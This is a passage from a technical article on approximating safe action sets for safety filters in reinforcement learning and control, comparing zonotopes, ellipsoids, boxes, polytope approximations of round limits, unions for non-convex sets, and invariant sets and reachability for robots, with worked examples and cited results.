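3. Shorten the generators that align closely with this direction, rescale the space and return to step 2.

A run takes on the order of log log n rounds. For any hidden limit, there is a reasonable chance that one of the recorded points gets at least a constant times √(log n/n) of the way to the inner zonotope's furthest point in the direction of that limit. The algorithm repeats the runs and tests every recorded point. If one lies outside the outer set, containment certainly fails. If none does, then with high probability the inner zonotope would fit inside the outer set after shrinking by a factor proportional to √(n/log n).

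This factor is the best possible for any algorithm that gets information about the outer set only by testing a polynomial number of points. For 10,000 generators in 1,000 dimensions, it is about 12, ignoring the constant, compared with 100 for √m. The result is more a theoretical advance than a tool for safety filters, since a designer can rarely accept shrinking a set twelvefold. Sampling and the stochastic methods in Kulmburg, Brkan and Althoff's *Search-based and Stochastic Solutions to the Zonotope and Ellipsotope Containment Problems* are better suited to finding counterexamples. The linear test is preferable for certifying a safe set because its positive results are always correct.

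### Fitting a zonotope inside a safe set

Someone still has to find a zonotope that lies inside the true safe set. The usual way is to fix the directions of the generators and let an optimiser choose the centre and the lengths. If the safe set consists of inequalities r·a ≤ β and the directions are d₁, …, dₚ with lengths l₁, …, lₚ, each inequality becomes

r·c + l₁|r·d₁| + … + lₚ|r·dₚ| ≤ β,

which is linear in the centre and the lengths.

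Walter and colleagues compute a zonotope of safe actions from a set of safe states. They draw the directions of its generators at random and choose the lengths that maximise their product. The zonotope must stay within the machine's possible actions, and every state it could lead to must be safe. The linear containment test enforces the second condition. The test remains linear when the inner set's generators are unknown, so the problem is convex if the model is linear.

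The product of the lengths replaces the volume, which is hard to compute. An exact formula for the walker's zonotope would sum 1,947,792 determinants, one for each way to choose six of the 36 generators. The product is proportional to the volume only with exactly n generators. With more, it favours round zonotopes over long ones, even if the true safe set is long. Walter and colleagues therefore advise against using many more generators than controls.

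For the cart, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1), this method returns the hexagon. No larger zonotope fits inside the cart's safe set. But the hexagon excludes standing still, the action (0, 0), because a symmetric set centred at (0.5, 0.5) that excludes fast, sharp turns must also exclude the opposite corner. Walter and colleagues describe the same limitation near the edge of the action space, where the distance to the nearest boundary restricts the zonotope in both directions.

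If the controller only needs a centre for the rays along which it pulls actions, it doesn't have to fit a zonotope. It can find the safe action nearest to the proposed one, continue in the same direction to the far edge of the safe set, and use the midpoint between those two boundary points as the centre. From the cart's action (0.9, 0.8), the line enters the safe set at (0.8, 0.7) and leaves it at (0.1, 0), so the centre is (0.45, 0.35). This requires a quadratic program and a line search instead of a larger conic program. It applies only to unsafe actions and leaves safe ones unchanged.

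Walter and colleagues compared the two using a learning algorithm that computes derivatives through the simulator. The table shows the average return (higher is better) across those of the ten runs that converged.

| Task | Fitted zonotope | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | −8 | −8 |
| Stabilising a quadrotor | −251 | −432 |
| Running a household's battery and heat pump | −8,793 | −79,594 |

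On the pendulum, which has a single control, both methods find the exact centre. On the other two tasks, the fitted zonotope led to much better controllers. Walter and colleagues attribute this to smoothness, since the zonotope method moves safe and unsafe actions by one continuous rule. But fitting is slow. Even on the pendulum, training with fitted zonotopes took 7.5 to 9.9 times as long as training without any safeguard, while nearest-point correction took 4.5 to 5.1 times as long. Walter and colleagues used a general-purpose optimisation package, and custom software could reduce both training times.

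### Constrained and polynomial zonotopes

A *constrained zonotope*, which Scott, Raimondo and colleagues (2016) introduced, adds linear equations that the weights must satisfy. This is enough to describe any polytope, symmetric or not. The cart's original set, for example, starts from the square with centre (0.5, 0.5) and generators (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). In terms of the weights, the tipping limit is β₁ + β₂ ≤ 1. To turn it into an equation, add a third generator (0, 0), which moves nothing, and require

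β₁ + β₂ = 1.5β₃ − 0.5.

As β₃ runs from −1 to 1, the right-hand side runs from −2 to 1, which covers exactly the sums the limit allows, and the set now includes standing still.

Like ordinary zonotopes, constrained zonotopes allow exact linear maps and Minkowski sums, and they also allow exact intersections. But each new limit adds a generator and an equation, so the description still grows. The equations also mean that c may lie outside the set, and that checking whether the set is empty requires solving a linear program. Checking containment is no easier than for ordinary zonotopes.

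Reduction also requires different methods. *Set operations and order reductions for constrained zonotopes* (2020) removes one generator and one equation at a time. If the equations and the limits on the other weights keep some weight between −1 and 1, the method can use an equation to eliminate that weight without changing the set. Otherwise, it scales the reduced set until it fits inside the original. The paper fits ordinary zonotopes and boxes inside constrained zonotopes in a similar way.

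*Polynomial zonotopes* allow products and powers of the weights. For example, the points (β, β²) form an arc, and adding a short generator thickens it into a banana shape. *Ellipsotopes* (2021) notes that polynomial zonotopes need not be convex. This makes them useful for predicting the motion of machines that turn, whose possible positions often form curved regions.

Linear programming can no longer determine whether a point is in the set when the set is a polynomial zonotope. For example, any whole numbers k₁, …, kₚ define a set of points (β₁², …, βₚ², k₁β₁ + … + kₚβₚ). The point (1, …, 1, 0) belongs to this set only if every weight βᵢ is 1 or −1 and the signed sum is zero. This requires splitting the numbers into two groups with equal totals, which is a standard NP-hard problem. A mixture of two permitted actions may also be forbidden, so finding the nearest safe action is no longer a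 convex problem. Polynomial zonotopes are therefore better suited to predicting states than to filtering actions.

### Ellipsoids

An *ellipsoid* is a stretched and rotated ball. It consists of all actions a with

(a − c)ᵀ Q⁻¹ (a − c) ≤ 1,

where c is the centre and Q is a symmetric matrix that sets the directions and lengths of the axes. One can also write it like a zonotope, as c plus a combination of generators, but with the squares of the weights adding up to at most 1.

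The size of an ellipsoid test depends only on the dimension. In six dimensions, describing an ellipsoid takes 27 numbers, six for the centre and 21 for the matrix. Testing an action in n dimensions takes about n² multiplications and no linear program, so 1,000 controls need about a million multiplications. Sometimes an ellipsoid describes the safe set exactly, as with the walker's battery limit.

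A linear map turns an ellipsoid into another ellipsoid, so the result can be represented exactly, but the sum or intersection of two ellipsoids is generally not an ellipsoid. Adding a line segment to a disc, for example, gives the shape of a running track. A program that uses only ellipsoids has to replace such a shape with an ellipsoid inside or around it.

How hard it is to fit an ellipsoid to a polytope depends on the polytope's description. To fit the largest ellipsoid inside a list of inequalities, write the ellipsoid as c + Gu, where u runs over the unit ball. It satisfies r·a ≤ β exactly when

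r·c + ‖Gᵀr‖ ≤ β.

Each inequality gives one such condition, and all of them are convex. Maximising the volume subject to them is a convex problem that standard software solves efficiently. Finding the smallest ellipsoid around a polytope given as a list of corners is also a convex problem, because an ellipsoid that contains every corner contains the whole polytope.

The other two pairings are NP-hard. An ellipsoid around a set given by inequalities must contain all the corners, which aren't listed in the inequalities and may be exponentially many. Likewise, an ellipsoid inside a set given by corners must stay within all its facets. Fortunately, engineers usually write limits on permitted actions as inequalities and want an inner approximation, which is one of the tractable pairings.

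The largest ellipse inside the cart's set is

4(a₁ + a₂ − 1)² + (4/3)(a₁ − a₂)² ≤ 1.

The ellipse is centred at (0.5, 0.5) and touches the tipping limit at (0.75, 0.75). The action (0.8, 0.7) is also on the tipping limit, but it gives a value of about 1.01, which puts it just outside the ellipse because the boundary is at 1. Standing still gives a value of 4, so the ellipse excludes it too.

Containment is also easier to check with ellipsoids. Kulmburg and colleagues show that a convex program can check whether one ellipsoid lies inside another. Checking whether a zonotope lies inside an ellipsoid is NP-hard, but a convex program can estimate how much the ellipsoid must be enlarged to contain the zonotope, to within a factor of √(π/2), about 1.25, in any dimension.

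They also compared the two shapes on a line of vehicles that must not collide, with two state variables per vehicle. For each shape, they computed a set of safe states and a controller that keeps the vehicles safe. To find the weights of the starting state, the controller must solve a linear program for the zonotope but only multiply by a matrix for the ellipsoid.

| Vehicles | Computing the set: ellipsoid | Computing the set: zonotope | Running the controller: ellipsoid | Running the controller: zonotope |
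|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 s | 4 s | 0.3 ms | 3.6 ms |
| 6 | 77 s | 103 s | 0.9 ms | 5.4 ms |
| 10 | 1,066 s | 1,825 s | 1.2 ms | 5.9 ms |

An earlier method took 21,875 seconds for four vehicles and would have taken several days for six. The ellipsoids were faster throughout, but the zonotopes covered more of the safe states. Both are fast enough for most controllers, but half an hour is too long to compute a set that has to change with the state.

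Converting between zonotopes and ellipsoids loses accuracy. Gassmann and Althoff (2020) use faster approximations because, they report, methods that optimise the volume either don't exist or need the zonotope's facets or corners.

### Boxes

A box gives each control its own interval. It takes 2n numbers to store, and a controller can test an action with 2n comparisons. Correcting an action is just as quick, because moving each out-of-range entry to the nearest end of its interval gives the nearest action in the box. The intersection of two boxes is a box, and comparing their intervals shows whether one lies inside the other. Finding the largest box that satisfies a list of inequalities is a convex problem. However, a rotated box is generally not a box, and the permitted range of one control can't depend on the value of another. The cart's largest safe box limits both speed and turn to 0.75.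 It includes standing still, which the hexagon and the ellipse exclude, but it excludes driving straight at top speed.

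## What the substitutes leave out or let in

In two dimensions, a simpler set leaves out fairly little. The cart's largest safe box covers 64% of the area of its safe set, the largest ellipse 78% and the hexagon 86%. But if the simpler set excludes full speed or standing still, that loss may matter more than its share of the area. With more controls, the percentages fall quickly and become a worse guide to what the agent has lost.

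An inner approximation blocks some safe actions, so its errors usually make the machine less useful. They can also make it less safe if they block an action required in an emergency, such as braking. A designer can prevent this by listing the emergency action separately and permitting it whenever it is in the true set.

An outer approximation permits some unsafe actions. Even if these are a tiny fraction of the set, an agent that gains by exceeding the true limit will pick them far more often than it would by chance. Outer approximations are still useful for screening. An action outside the outer set is unsafe and one inside an inner set is safe, so only the actions in between need a slower, exact test.

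### A budget shared by several accounts

Suppose an agent decides how much to spend from each of n accounts. The amounts a₁, …, aₙ can't be negative, and their total may be at most B. The safe set is a simplex with n + 1 inequalities, and testing an action takes little more than adding up the amounts. A set this simple doesn't need a substitute, but we can use it to calculate exactly what each substitute would lose. Separate limits for each account, which form a box, would be a realistic substitute if a different system handled each account and couldn't see what the others spent.

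If the limits are u₁, …, uₙ and the box includes spending nothing, it fits inside the budget exactly when the limits add up to at most B. Its volume is the product of the limits, which is largest when they are all equal. So the largest such box allows B/n per account. The simplex has volume Bⁿ/n!, and the box therefore keeps

(B/n)ⁿ ÷ (Bⁿ/n!) = n!/nⁿ

of it. This is 50% for two accounts and 0.036% for ten. Tilting the box doesn't help, according to a theorem in a survey by Lassak and Szarek (2026), *Banach-Mazur distance and related methods of comparing convex bodies*: no parallelotope inside a simplex has a larger share of its volume.

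The smallest box around the simplex allows B for every account, since any one account may use the whole budget, so it permits a total of nB. With ten accounts and a budget of $1,000, the inner box allows $100 per account, while the outer box lets the agent spend $10,000 in total. Measured by volume, only one in 3.6 million actions in the outer box is within the budget.

### Volume, scaling factor and reward

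Volume exaggerates losses in high dimensions, so the figure of 0.036% makes the inner box look worse than it is. Shrinking every side of a set by 10% leaves 35% of its volume in ten dimensions and 0.003% in a hundred. Mathematicians correct for this by taking the n-th root of the ratio of volumes, as Lassak and Szarek do in their definition of the *volume ratio*. For the spending box, the n-th root of n!/nⁿ is 0.45 with ten accounts and never falls below 1/e, about 0.37. By this measure, the box is a reasonable substitute however many accounts there are.

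The *scaling factor* is how many times larger the inner set must be to cover the true set. The box must grow tenfold from its corner at zero to include spending the full $1,000 from one account, so its scaling factor is 10, or n in general. The Banach–Mazur distance, the subject of Lassak and Szarek's survey, is the smallest scaling factor one can get by also moving, stretching and tilting one of the shapes.

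The designer cares about how much the box lowers the best achievable reward, which depends on the task. An agent that has to pay ten invoices of $100 from ten different accounts loses no reward by staying inside the box, but an agent that has to pay one invoice of $1,000 from one account can pay only $100 of it.

The scaling factor limits this loss. Enlarging the box tenfold covers every permitted spending plan, so dividing any such plan by ten gives a plan inside the original box. The agent can therefore get at least a tenth of the best reward, as long as spending nothing earns nothing and returns to spending are constant or diminishing.

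A set can keep almost all of the volume and still lose much of the reward. Suppose the designer adds a cap of $500 per account to the shared budget of $1,000. A given account exceeds a fraction t of the budget in (1 − t)ⁿ of the simplex, which is 1/1,024 for t = ½ and ten accounts. Two accounts can't both exceed half the budget, so the caps remove 10/1,024 of the volume, or about 1%. But they halve the largest payment the agent can make from one account, and so halve the reward on the large invoice. The box loses no reward on the ten small invoices, even though it keeps only 0.036% of the volume.

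Volume is the right measure when actions are random, as when a program draws them uniformly until one is safe. It is misleading when the agent optimises, because the best actions tend to be at corners and edges, which take up very little volume in high dimensions.

### What symmetry costs

Zonotopes and ellipsoids are both symmetric about their centre, and this alone rules out most large payments. Let c be the centre of any symmetric set inside the budget. If the set permits an action a, it also permits the mirror image 2c − a. Spending can't be negative, so 2cᵢ − aᵢ ≥ 0, which means that

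aᵢ ≤ 2cᵢ for every account.

The zonotope's centre c is within the budget B, so its entries add up to at most B. The limits 2cᵢ therefore add up to at most 2B, and their average over n accounts is at most 2B/n. With ten accounts and a $1,000 budget, the average limit is at most $200 per account, however many generators the zonotope has.

The limits can average 2B/n only if every plan in the set spends exactly $1,000, because the centre then spends the whole budget and the mirror image of any cheaper plan would exceed it. If the set permits spending nothing, it must also permit the mirror image of that plan, 2c. The entries of 2c then add up to at most B, so the average limit is at most B/n. The plain box achieves this average, so no zonotope or ellipsoid that includes spending nothing can allow more per account on average.

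*The John Theorem for Simplex* (2010) proves that the largest ellipsoid in a regular simplex is its inscribed ball, so the largest ellipsoid inside the budget is a stretched version of that ball. For ten accounts, it keeps 0.017% of the volume, less than half as much as the box, but allows up to $182 from any one account, almost twice as much as the box. It also forces the agent to spend at least $818 in total, because the ellipsoid is symmetric about its centre, where spending totals $909, and its most expensive plan totals $1,000. Every plan in the ellipsoid respects the budget, but few people would want a safety limit that forces an agent to spend money.

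A theorem of Fritz John bounds how much of a convex set an ellipsoid inside it must leave out. The largest ellipsoid inside an n-dimensional convex set covers the whole set when enlarged n times about its centre, or √n times if the set is centrally symmetric.

Lassak and Szarek outline the proof. For a symmetric set, stretch the space so that the largest ellipsoid becomes a ball of radius 1 around the origin. The ball touches the boundary of the set at some points y₁, …, y_N, and John showed that one can give these points positive weights λ₁, …, λ_N that add up to n, such that

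‖x‖² = λ₁(y₁·x)² + … + λ_N(y_N·x)² for every point x.

At each contact point, the set lies between the plane tangent to the ball there and, by symmetry, the parallel plane on the opposite side, so yₖ·x is between −1 and 1 for every x in the set. The right-hand side of the formula is then at most the sum of the weights, which is n, so no point of the set is further than √n from the centre. In a cube, the ball touches each of the 2n facets at its centre, each contact point has weight ½, and the formula reduces to Pythagoras' theorem.

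Both factors are the best possible, because the cube and the cross-polytope require √n and a simplex requires n. Lassak and Szarek report that the smallest scaling factor between a simplex and any symmetric set is exactly n, so no other symmetric shape fits a simplex better than an ellipsoid does. Zonotopes are symmetric, so adding generators to one can't reduce the factor of 10 for the ten accounts.

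Boxes have weaker guarantees than ellipsoids. The largest parallelotope inside a convex set may have to grow by a factor of 2n − 1 about its centre to cover the set, as the spending box does. Its centre allots $50 to each account, so reaching $1,000 in one of them requires a factor of 19. For symmetric sets, the best parallelotope needs a factor of about n^(2/3) in the worst case, up to constants and powers of log n, compared with √n for ellipsoids. In 1,000 dimensions, n^(2/3) is 100 and √n is about 32. Omer Friedland's proof that the exponent of ⅔ can't be lowered is recent and AI-assisted.

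The measures also give different results for a ball inside a cube. Suppose each motor of a robot has a torque limit of ±1, so the allowed torques form a cube, and a designer replaces that cube with the largest ball that fits inside it. The last column shows how much of its maximum torque each motor can use when all the motors push equally hard, which is where the ball falls furthest short of the cube.

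| Motors | Share of volume | n-th root of that share | Torque when all motors push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8% | 0.66 | 41% |
| 20 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.42 | 22% |
| 100 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷⁰ | 0.20 | 10% |

With 100 motors, actions drawn uniformly from the cube would practically never land inside the ball. But if reward is proportional to the torques, an agent restricted to the ball can still earn at least a tenth of the maximum reward available in the cube, and all of it if the task needs only one motor.

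### How many flat sides a round limit needs

Sometimes the true limit is round but the software accepts only linear inequalities. Limits on total power are often round, like the walker's limit on the sum of its squared motor commands. A polytope then has to approximate a ball, and the question is how many facets it needs.

Ball (1997), in *An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry*, gives a short argument that it needs a great many. Suppose a polytope contains the ball of radius 1 and lies inside the ball of radius d. Then in every direction, some facet must cut off the polytope before it reaches distance d. A single facet can do this only for directions that make a small enough angle with its own, and these form a cap on the sphere. In high dimensions, such a cap covers very little of the sphere, at most a fraction e^(−n/(2d²)). The caps of all N facets together must cover everything,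 so N is at least e^(n/(2d²)). Turned round, this means that the scaling factor is at least

√(n/(2 ln N)),

and for symmetric polytopes this holds even if one may stretch and tilt them first.

With a million facets, the scaling factor is at least 1.9 for 100 controls and at least 6 for 1,000. Reducing it to 2 for 1,000 controls would take at least e¹²⁵ facets, about 10⁵⁴. Ball also proves that 4ⁿ facets are always enough for a factor of 2 with n controls, which is only 4,096 facets for a robot with six motors.

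Sets without symmetry can be even harder to approximate. *Hardness of approximation of centered convex bodies by polytopes* (Huang and Rudelson, 2026) constructs convex sets for which N facets give a factor no better than about n/log N, with the enlargement measured from the set's centre of mass. The same bound holds for polytopes with N corners. For symmetric sets, about √(n/log N) is achievable, up to logarithmic factors. With 1,000 controls and a million facets, these expressions are about 72 and 8.5, ignoring constants. It is not known whether measuring from another point would help.

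Accepting a fixed error in volume doesn't much reduce the number of facets needed. Kur (2017) showed that about 10ⁿ facets can make the error a small fraction of the ball's volume, but that the error approaches 100% if the number of facets grows more slowly than exponentially in n.

Gorodzha, Hoehner and Kur proved in *Approximating the Euclidean Ball by Polytopes* (October 2026) that, for any fixed volume error, the number of corners needed to approximate a ball in n dimensions is exponential only in √n. They estimate that in 64 dimensions, with an error of 25%, a random construction needs about 1.2 × 10¹⁰ corners, whereas one with facets needs 3.0 × 10²¹.

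This result is less useful for safety than it sounds, because the polytope's corners lie about n^(1/4) times the ball's radius from its center, ignoring constants. In 10,000 dimensions that is ten times the permitted radius and, since power is the square of the radius, a hundred times the permitted power. The corners add little volume because they narrow in every dimension at once. Each point on a facet is a weighted average of the facet's corners, and it is near a given corner only if that corner has a large weight. The weight is at least t for a fraction (1 − t)^(n−1) of the facet's points. For a weight of at least one half in 64 dimensions, this fraction is about 10⁻¹⁹.

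A random test of the polytope would therefore almost never find a spike. But a linear reward always reaches its maximum at a corner, so an optimising agent would choose one. Scaling the polytope down until the spikes fit inside the ball would make it safe, but would shrink it by a factor of about n^(1/4) in every direction.

The same paper proves that approximating a cube takes a number of corners exponential in n, even if one allows a fixed volume error and lets the corners lie outside the cube. This limits methods that work with lists of corners, such as the Vertex Networks of Zheng and colleagues. If a robot has independent torque limits on n motors, its set of allowed torques has 2ⁿ corners, and an approximation would still need exponentially many.

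The number of facets needed changes again if error is measured by how often the approximation puts a normally distributed action on the wrong side of the limit. This is a natural measure for learning agents, many of which draw their actions from a normal distribution. A ball of suitable size then needs a number of facets exponential only in √n. For a cross-polytope, the shape of the effort limit, *Gaussian Approximation of Convex Sets by Intersections of Halfspaces* (2023) gives a number exponential in n^(3/4) for an error of 1%, compared with 2ⁿ for an exact description. As with volume, a low error rate on random actions gives no assurance about actions an optimiser chooses.

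### Auxiliary variables for round limits

Auxiliary variables avoid the exponential number of facets. A construction by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, which Vielma, Dunning and colleagues (2015), in *Extended Formulations in Mixed Integer Conic Quadratic Programming*, explain, starts by splitting one round limit on many controls into limits on two numbers at a time. With four controls, it introduces t₁ and t₂ and requires

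a₁² + a₂² ≤ t₁², a₃² + a₄² ≤ t₂² and t₁² + t₂² ≤ 1.

With n controls, this takes n − 1 limits, each of which describes a disc whose radius may vary.

The construction then replaces each disc with a regular polygon, much like cutting a paper snowflake. If you fold a sheet several times through the same point, make one straight cut and unfold it, you get a polygon with many equal sides. In the inequalities, each fold is a rotation followed by an absolute value and needs two auxiliary variables. With s folds, the polygon has 2ˢ sides.

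For 1,024 controls and seven folds, each disc is replaced by a 128-sided polygon that extends at most 0.03% beyond it. Over ten levels of pairing, the errors compound to about 0.3%. The whole description has about 15,000 auxiliary variables. By Ball's bound, a description without them would need more than 10²²⁰ facets for the same accuracy. The result is an outer approximation, but shrinking it by 0.3% makes it an inner one, a loss few designers would notice.

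Vielma and colleagues also describe a case in which a plain list of limits becomes impractically long. The ball centred at (½, …, ½) with radius ½√(n − 1) stops just short of the corners of the n-dimensional unit cube. The midpoint of any two corners has at least one coordinate equal to ½, so it lies in the ball. An inequality that holds for the whole ball cannot exclude two corners, because it would then exclude their midpoint too. A polytope that contains the ball but none of the corners therefore needs a separate facet for each corner, which makes at least 2ⁿ facets. With auxiliary variables, 2n + 1 inequalities are enough.

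Folding also worsens numerical conditioning. In *On the Exponential Circuit Imbalance of the Ben-Tal Nemirovski Approximation*, Bondar and Vavasis (2026) study a measure of how strongly a change in one variable can force changes in others, even after the best rescaling. They prove that this measure is at least 2ˢ/π for s folds. The growth is a limited problem, because seven folds give a lower bound of only about 41 and the running time of the linear programming algorithm they discuss depends on the logarithm of the measure. They conjecture that any polyhedral description of a disc with the same accuracy has a similar imbalance.

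A filter that can multiply doesn't need the polygons, because it can square the controls, add the squares and compare the total with 1. The polygons are useful when a planner or verifier accepts only linear constraints.

### Two ways round an obstacle

All the shapes so far are convex, but some safe sets are not. Suppose the cart is approaching a pole and its action is how far to shift sideways, from 2 metres left (−2) to 2 metres right (2). A shift of less than half a metre in either direction hits the pole, so the safe set is two separate intervals, from −2 to −0.5 and from 0.5 to 2.

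The smallest convex set that contains both safe ranges runs from −2 to 2, including the quarter of that interval in which the cart hits the pole. An agent trying to save time would drive straight on, which is the middle of that quarter. A convex inner approximation has to lie entirely on one side. If it keeps only the right-hand route and someone is standing there, the cart has to stop even though the left is clear.

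With k poles in a row and one shift for each, there are 2ᵏ combinations of left and right. A convex inner set can contain only one of them, because its range for each shift is an interval that must lie on one side of that pole. For ten poles, it leaves out at least 1,023 of the 1,024 combinations, and adding facets or generators can't recover any of them.

Nearest-point correction also becomes unreliable. It changes a proposed shift of 0.01 to 0.5 and one of −0.01 to −0.5, so a little noise can send the cart to the other side. If the cart recalculates its route many times a second, it may switch back and forth between the two sides.

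The obvious remedy is a union of convex sets. The filter accepts an action if it lies in at least one of the sets. Otherwise, it can find the nearest point in each set and use the closest. *Ten Problems in Geobotics* (2024) describes such unions as a versatile technique for planning paths through free space, but notes that finding the smallest number of sets is extremely difficult. Designers can usually accept a few more sets than necessary, but finding the minimum even for a simple polygon in the plane is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

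A single description can also represent a union if some of the auxiliary variables are restricted to 0 or 1. In Balas's construction for rules joined by "or", one such variable selects the polytope that applies. The number of inequalities stays linear and the number of variables doubles. Conforti, Di Summa and Faenza (2017), in *Balas formulation for the union of polytopes is optimal*, prove that this size is the best possible in general for a formulation that gives the convex hull when the 0–1 variable may take fractional values. A *hybrid zonotope* also uses 0–1 variables, adding them to a constrained zonotope. *Informed Hybrid Zonotope-based Motion Planning Algorithm* (2025) cuts free space into convex pieces and stores them in one hybrid zonotope.

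Ten 0–1 variables are enough to describe all 1,024 routes around the ten poles. But these variables turn a linear program into a mixed-integer program, which is NP-hard to solve in general. If the shifts also depend on each other, for instance because the cart can swerve only so far between poles, the solver may have to try many of the combinations. Testing a finished plan is still easy, since the filter only has to check each pole and each swerve.

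Unions help with convex sets too. For the ten accounts, the designer could add ten boxes to the original one, each allowing $500 from one account and about $55 from each of the others. The new boxes increase the permitted volume by at most a quarter, but the largest payment allowed from a single account rises from $100 to $500.

### Refitting the set in each state

Another option is to keep a simple convex shape but compute a new one before every action. If the agent can split its payments, this recovers much of what the spending box loses. Suppose it needs only one account. It may first spend $100, a tenth of the budget. The remaining budget is $900, so the new box allows $90, then $81, and so on. After k payments it has spent a fraction

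1 − (1 − 1/n)ᵏ

of the budget, which is 65% after ten payments and 90% after 22. If the invoice has to be paid in one go, this doesn't help.

The designer could instead fit the box to the agent's request. An agent that asks for $1,000 from one account would get a box that allows $1,000 from that account and nothing from the others. But the program would then have to check whether the request fits the shared budget, which it could do without the box.

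Refitting makes more sense when the true set is complicated, as it is for a robot among obstacles. A method called IRIS grows a large obstacle-free polytope around a chosen seed point. According to *Towards Optimizing a Convex Cover of Collision-Free Space for Trajectory Generation* (2024), this takes a lot of computation, and most later work has tried to make it faster, for example by growing polytopes around the line segments of a path.

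The choice of seed determines the route, because a seed to the left of the pole gives a set of safe actions on the left. Maximising the polytope's volume can make this worse, since it favours open floor over a narrow doorway, even if the robot needs to go through the doorway.

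## Safe action sets for robots

An engineer can copy a robot's torque limits from the motors' data sheets. But most safety rules for robots concern the results of an action, such as whether the arm hits the shelf or the drone stays above the trees. The engineer then has to work out which actions obey these rules, and the answer depends on how the robot moves.

### From safe states to safe actions

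The cart in the earlier sections could choose its speed freely at every step. A heavy trolley on a straight track can't. Suppose it is d metres from a wall and moving towards it at v metres per second, with a top speed of 4. Once a second, it changes its speed by a, which lies between −1 and 1, and then travels at the new speed for one second:

new speed = v + a

new distance = d − v − a

The trolley's distance from the wall must not fall below zero. If the trolley is 5 metres away and moving towards the wall at 3 metres per second, even full acceleration obeys this rule for the next second, leaving the trolley 1 metre from the wall at 4 metres per second. No action can then prevent a collision, because full braking only reduces the speed to 3 metres per second, which takes the trolley 2 metres past the wall. Tabas and Zhang (2021), in *A Set-Theoretic Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning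 in Power Systems*, make this criticism of the method of Zheng and colleagues, which guarantees safety only one step ahead.

To avoid such dead ends, the trolley has to stay in a *control invariant set*. This is a set of safe states where the trolley always has at least one permitted action that keeps it in the set. If disturbances can push the trolley, that action has to keep it there under all of them.

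After k seconds of full braking, a trolley that hasn't stopped yet has travelled kv − k(k + 1)/2 metres. The invariant set therefore consists of all states with 0 ≤ v ≤ 4 and

d ≥ 0, d ≥ v − 1, d ≥ 2v − 3 and d ≥ 3v − 6.

At top speed, the trolley needs 6 metres.

These limits on the state translate directly into limits on the action. For any linear machine, let s be the list of state variables and Ls + Ma the next state. If the invariant set is Fs ≤ g and the motors allow Ha ≤ h, then the next state is in the set when F(Ls + Ma) ≤ g. Moving the known part to the right gives the safe action set that Tabas and Zhang use:

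(FM)a ≤ g − FLs and Ha ≤ h.

For the trolley at 5 metres and a speed of 3, the rows are as follows.

| Limit on the next state | Resulting limit on a |
|---|---|
| speed at most 4 | a ≤ 1 |
| distance at least 0 | a ≤ 2 |
| distance at least speed − 1 | a ≤ 0 |
| distance at least 2 × speed − 3 | a ≤ −1/3 |
| distance at least 3 × speed − 6 | a ≤ −1/4 |

The trolley must therefore slow down by at least a third of a metre per second. If it slows by exactly that much and then brakes as hard as it can, it stops at the wall.

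The matrix FM is the same in every state, so a program only has to update the right-hand side, which takes very little computation. The action must satisfy one limit for each limit that describes the invariant set, plus the motors' own limits. The difficulty is in finding F and g, which describe a set with more dimensions than the action space. A seven-joint arm has seven torques but fourteen state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint.

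Tabas and Zhang tested their method on a power generator with two state variables and one control. A learning agent penalized for violations kept breaking the limits during both training and testing, while the one restricted to the safe action set stayed within them.

### Computing an invariant set

The most general method is *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*. It lays a grid over the state space and computes a value for each grid point, which is the smallest safety margin the machine will ever have if it starts there and acts as well as possible. Each state's value starts as its current margin. The method then repeatedly replaces each value with the smaller of the state's initial margin and the best value any action can reach at the next step. When the values stop changing, the states with values of zero or more form the largest possible invariant set.

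This method works for nonlinear machines and for sets of any shape, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 50 points per variable, the trolley needs 2,500 grid points. Six state variables need 1.6 × 10¹⁰ points, or about 62 gigabytes at four bytes per point. A drone has twelve state variables, for its position, its orientation and the rates at which both change, so its grid would have 2.4 × 10²⁰ points and fill about a billion terabytes. Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022) add in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection* that a common version of the method needs a separate calculation for each unsafe region.

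A method called DeepReach replaces the grid with a neural network. *Bridging Dimensions* (Geng, Baldauf and colleagues, 2023) reports that it has extended Hamilton–Jacobi methods to tens of state variables. But a network can be wrong in places, so someone has to check its output before relying on it as a guarantee.

For linear machines, a program can use polytopes instead of a grid. It starts with the list of limits on the state, removes every state from which no action leads back into the set, and then repeats this with the smaller set. For the trolley, the first round adds the limit d ≥ v − 1, the second adds d ≥ 2v − 3 and the third adds d ≥ 3v − 6. The fourth round adds no new limit, so the program stops.

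In each round, the program must determine whether a suitable action exists, so it has to eliminate the action from the inequalities. This requires computing a projection, which is NP-hard in general and can produce very long lists of inequalities. Guessing an invariant polytope doesn't avoid the difficulty, because Villanueva and Houska proved that checking the guess is coNP-complete.

### Predicting a few seconds ahead

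A controller can predict the next few seconds and accept an action only if the machine stays safe and ends in a state where it can safely remain, such as a standstill. The prediction is a *reachable set*, which contains every state the machine could be in at a given time, whatever the disturbances. With this check, the controller may not need an invariant set that covers the whole state space.

Zonotopes make prediction fast for linear machines, even in high dimensions. With 100 state variables and 1,000 generators, one step takes about ten million multiplications. But robots with joints aren't linear, because the position of a hand depends on the sines and cosines of the joint angles.

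Kochdumper and colleagues use polynomial zonotopes, which can follow curved motion. They treat the action as an extra state variable that stays constant, and compute one reachable set for all available actions together. The formula for this set keeps the weights that define the action, so they can use it to identify which weights might lead to a collision. A point avoids an obstacle if it lies beyond at least one of the obstacle's sides. Because any side will do, replacing an unsafe action with the nearest safe one requires solving a mixed-integer program, unless the safe set is convex.

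They tested the method on four machines.

| Machine | State variables | Controls | Time per correction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real model racing car | 5 | 2 | 0.14 s | avoided an obstacle it had hit without correction |
| Simulated car in 2,000 traffic scenes | 4 | 2 | 0.043 s | collisions fell from 10 to 0 |
| Simulated drone in a vertical plane | 6 | 2 | 0.004 s | no violations, even in training |
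| Simulated drone in 100 tunnels | 10 | 3 | not given | average correction of 1.13 m/s, compared with 1.22 for an earlier method |

In the traffic scenes, the corrected car also reached its goal slightly more often, in 1,925 cases compared with 1,907 without correction. The drone in the vertical plane learned in 400,000 steps, while an agent trained with a penalty needed two million and still broke the limits after training.

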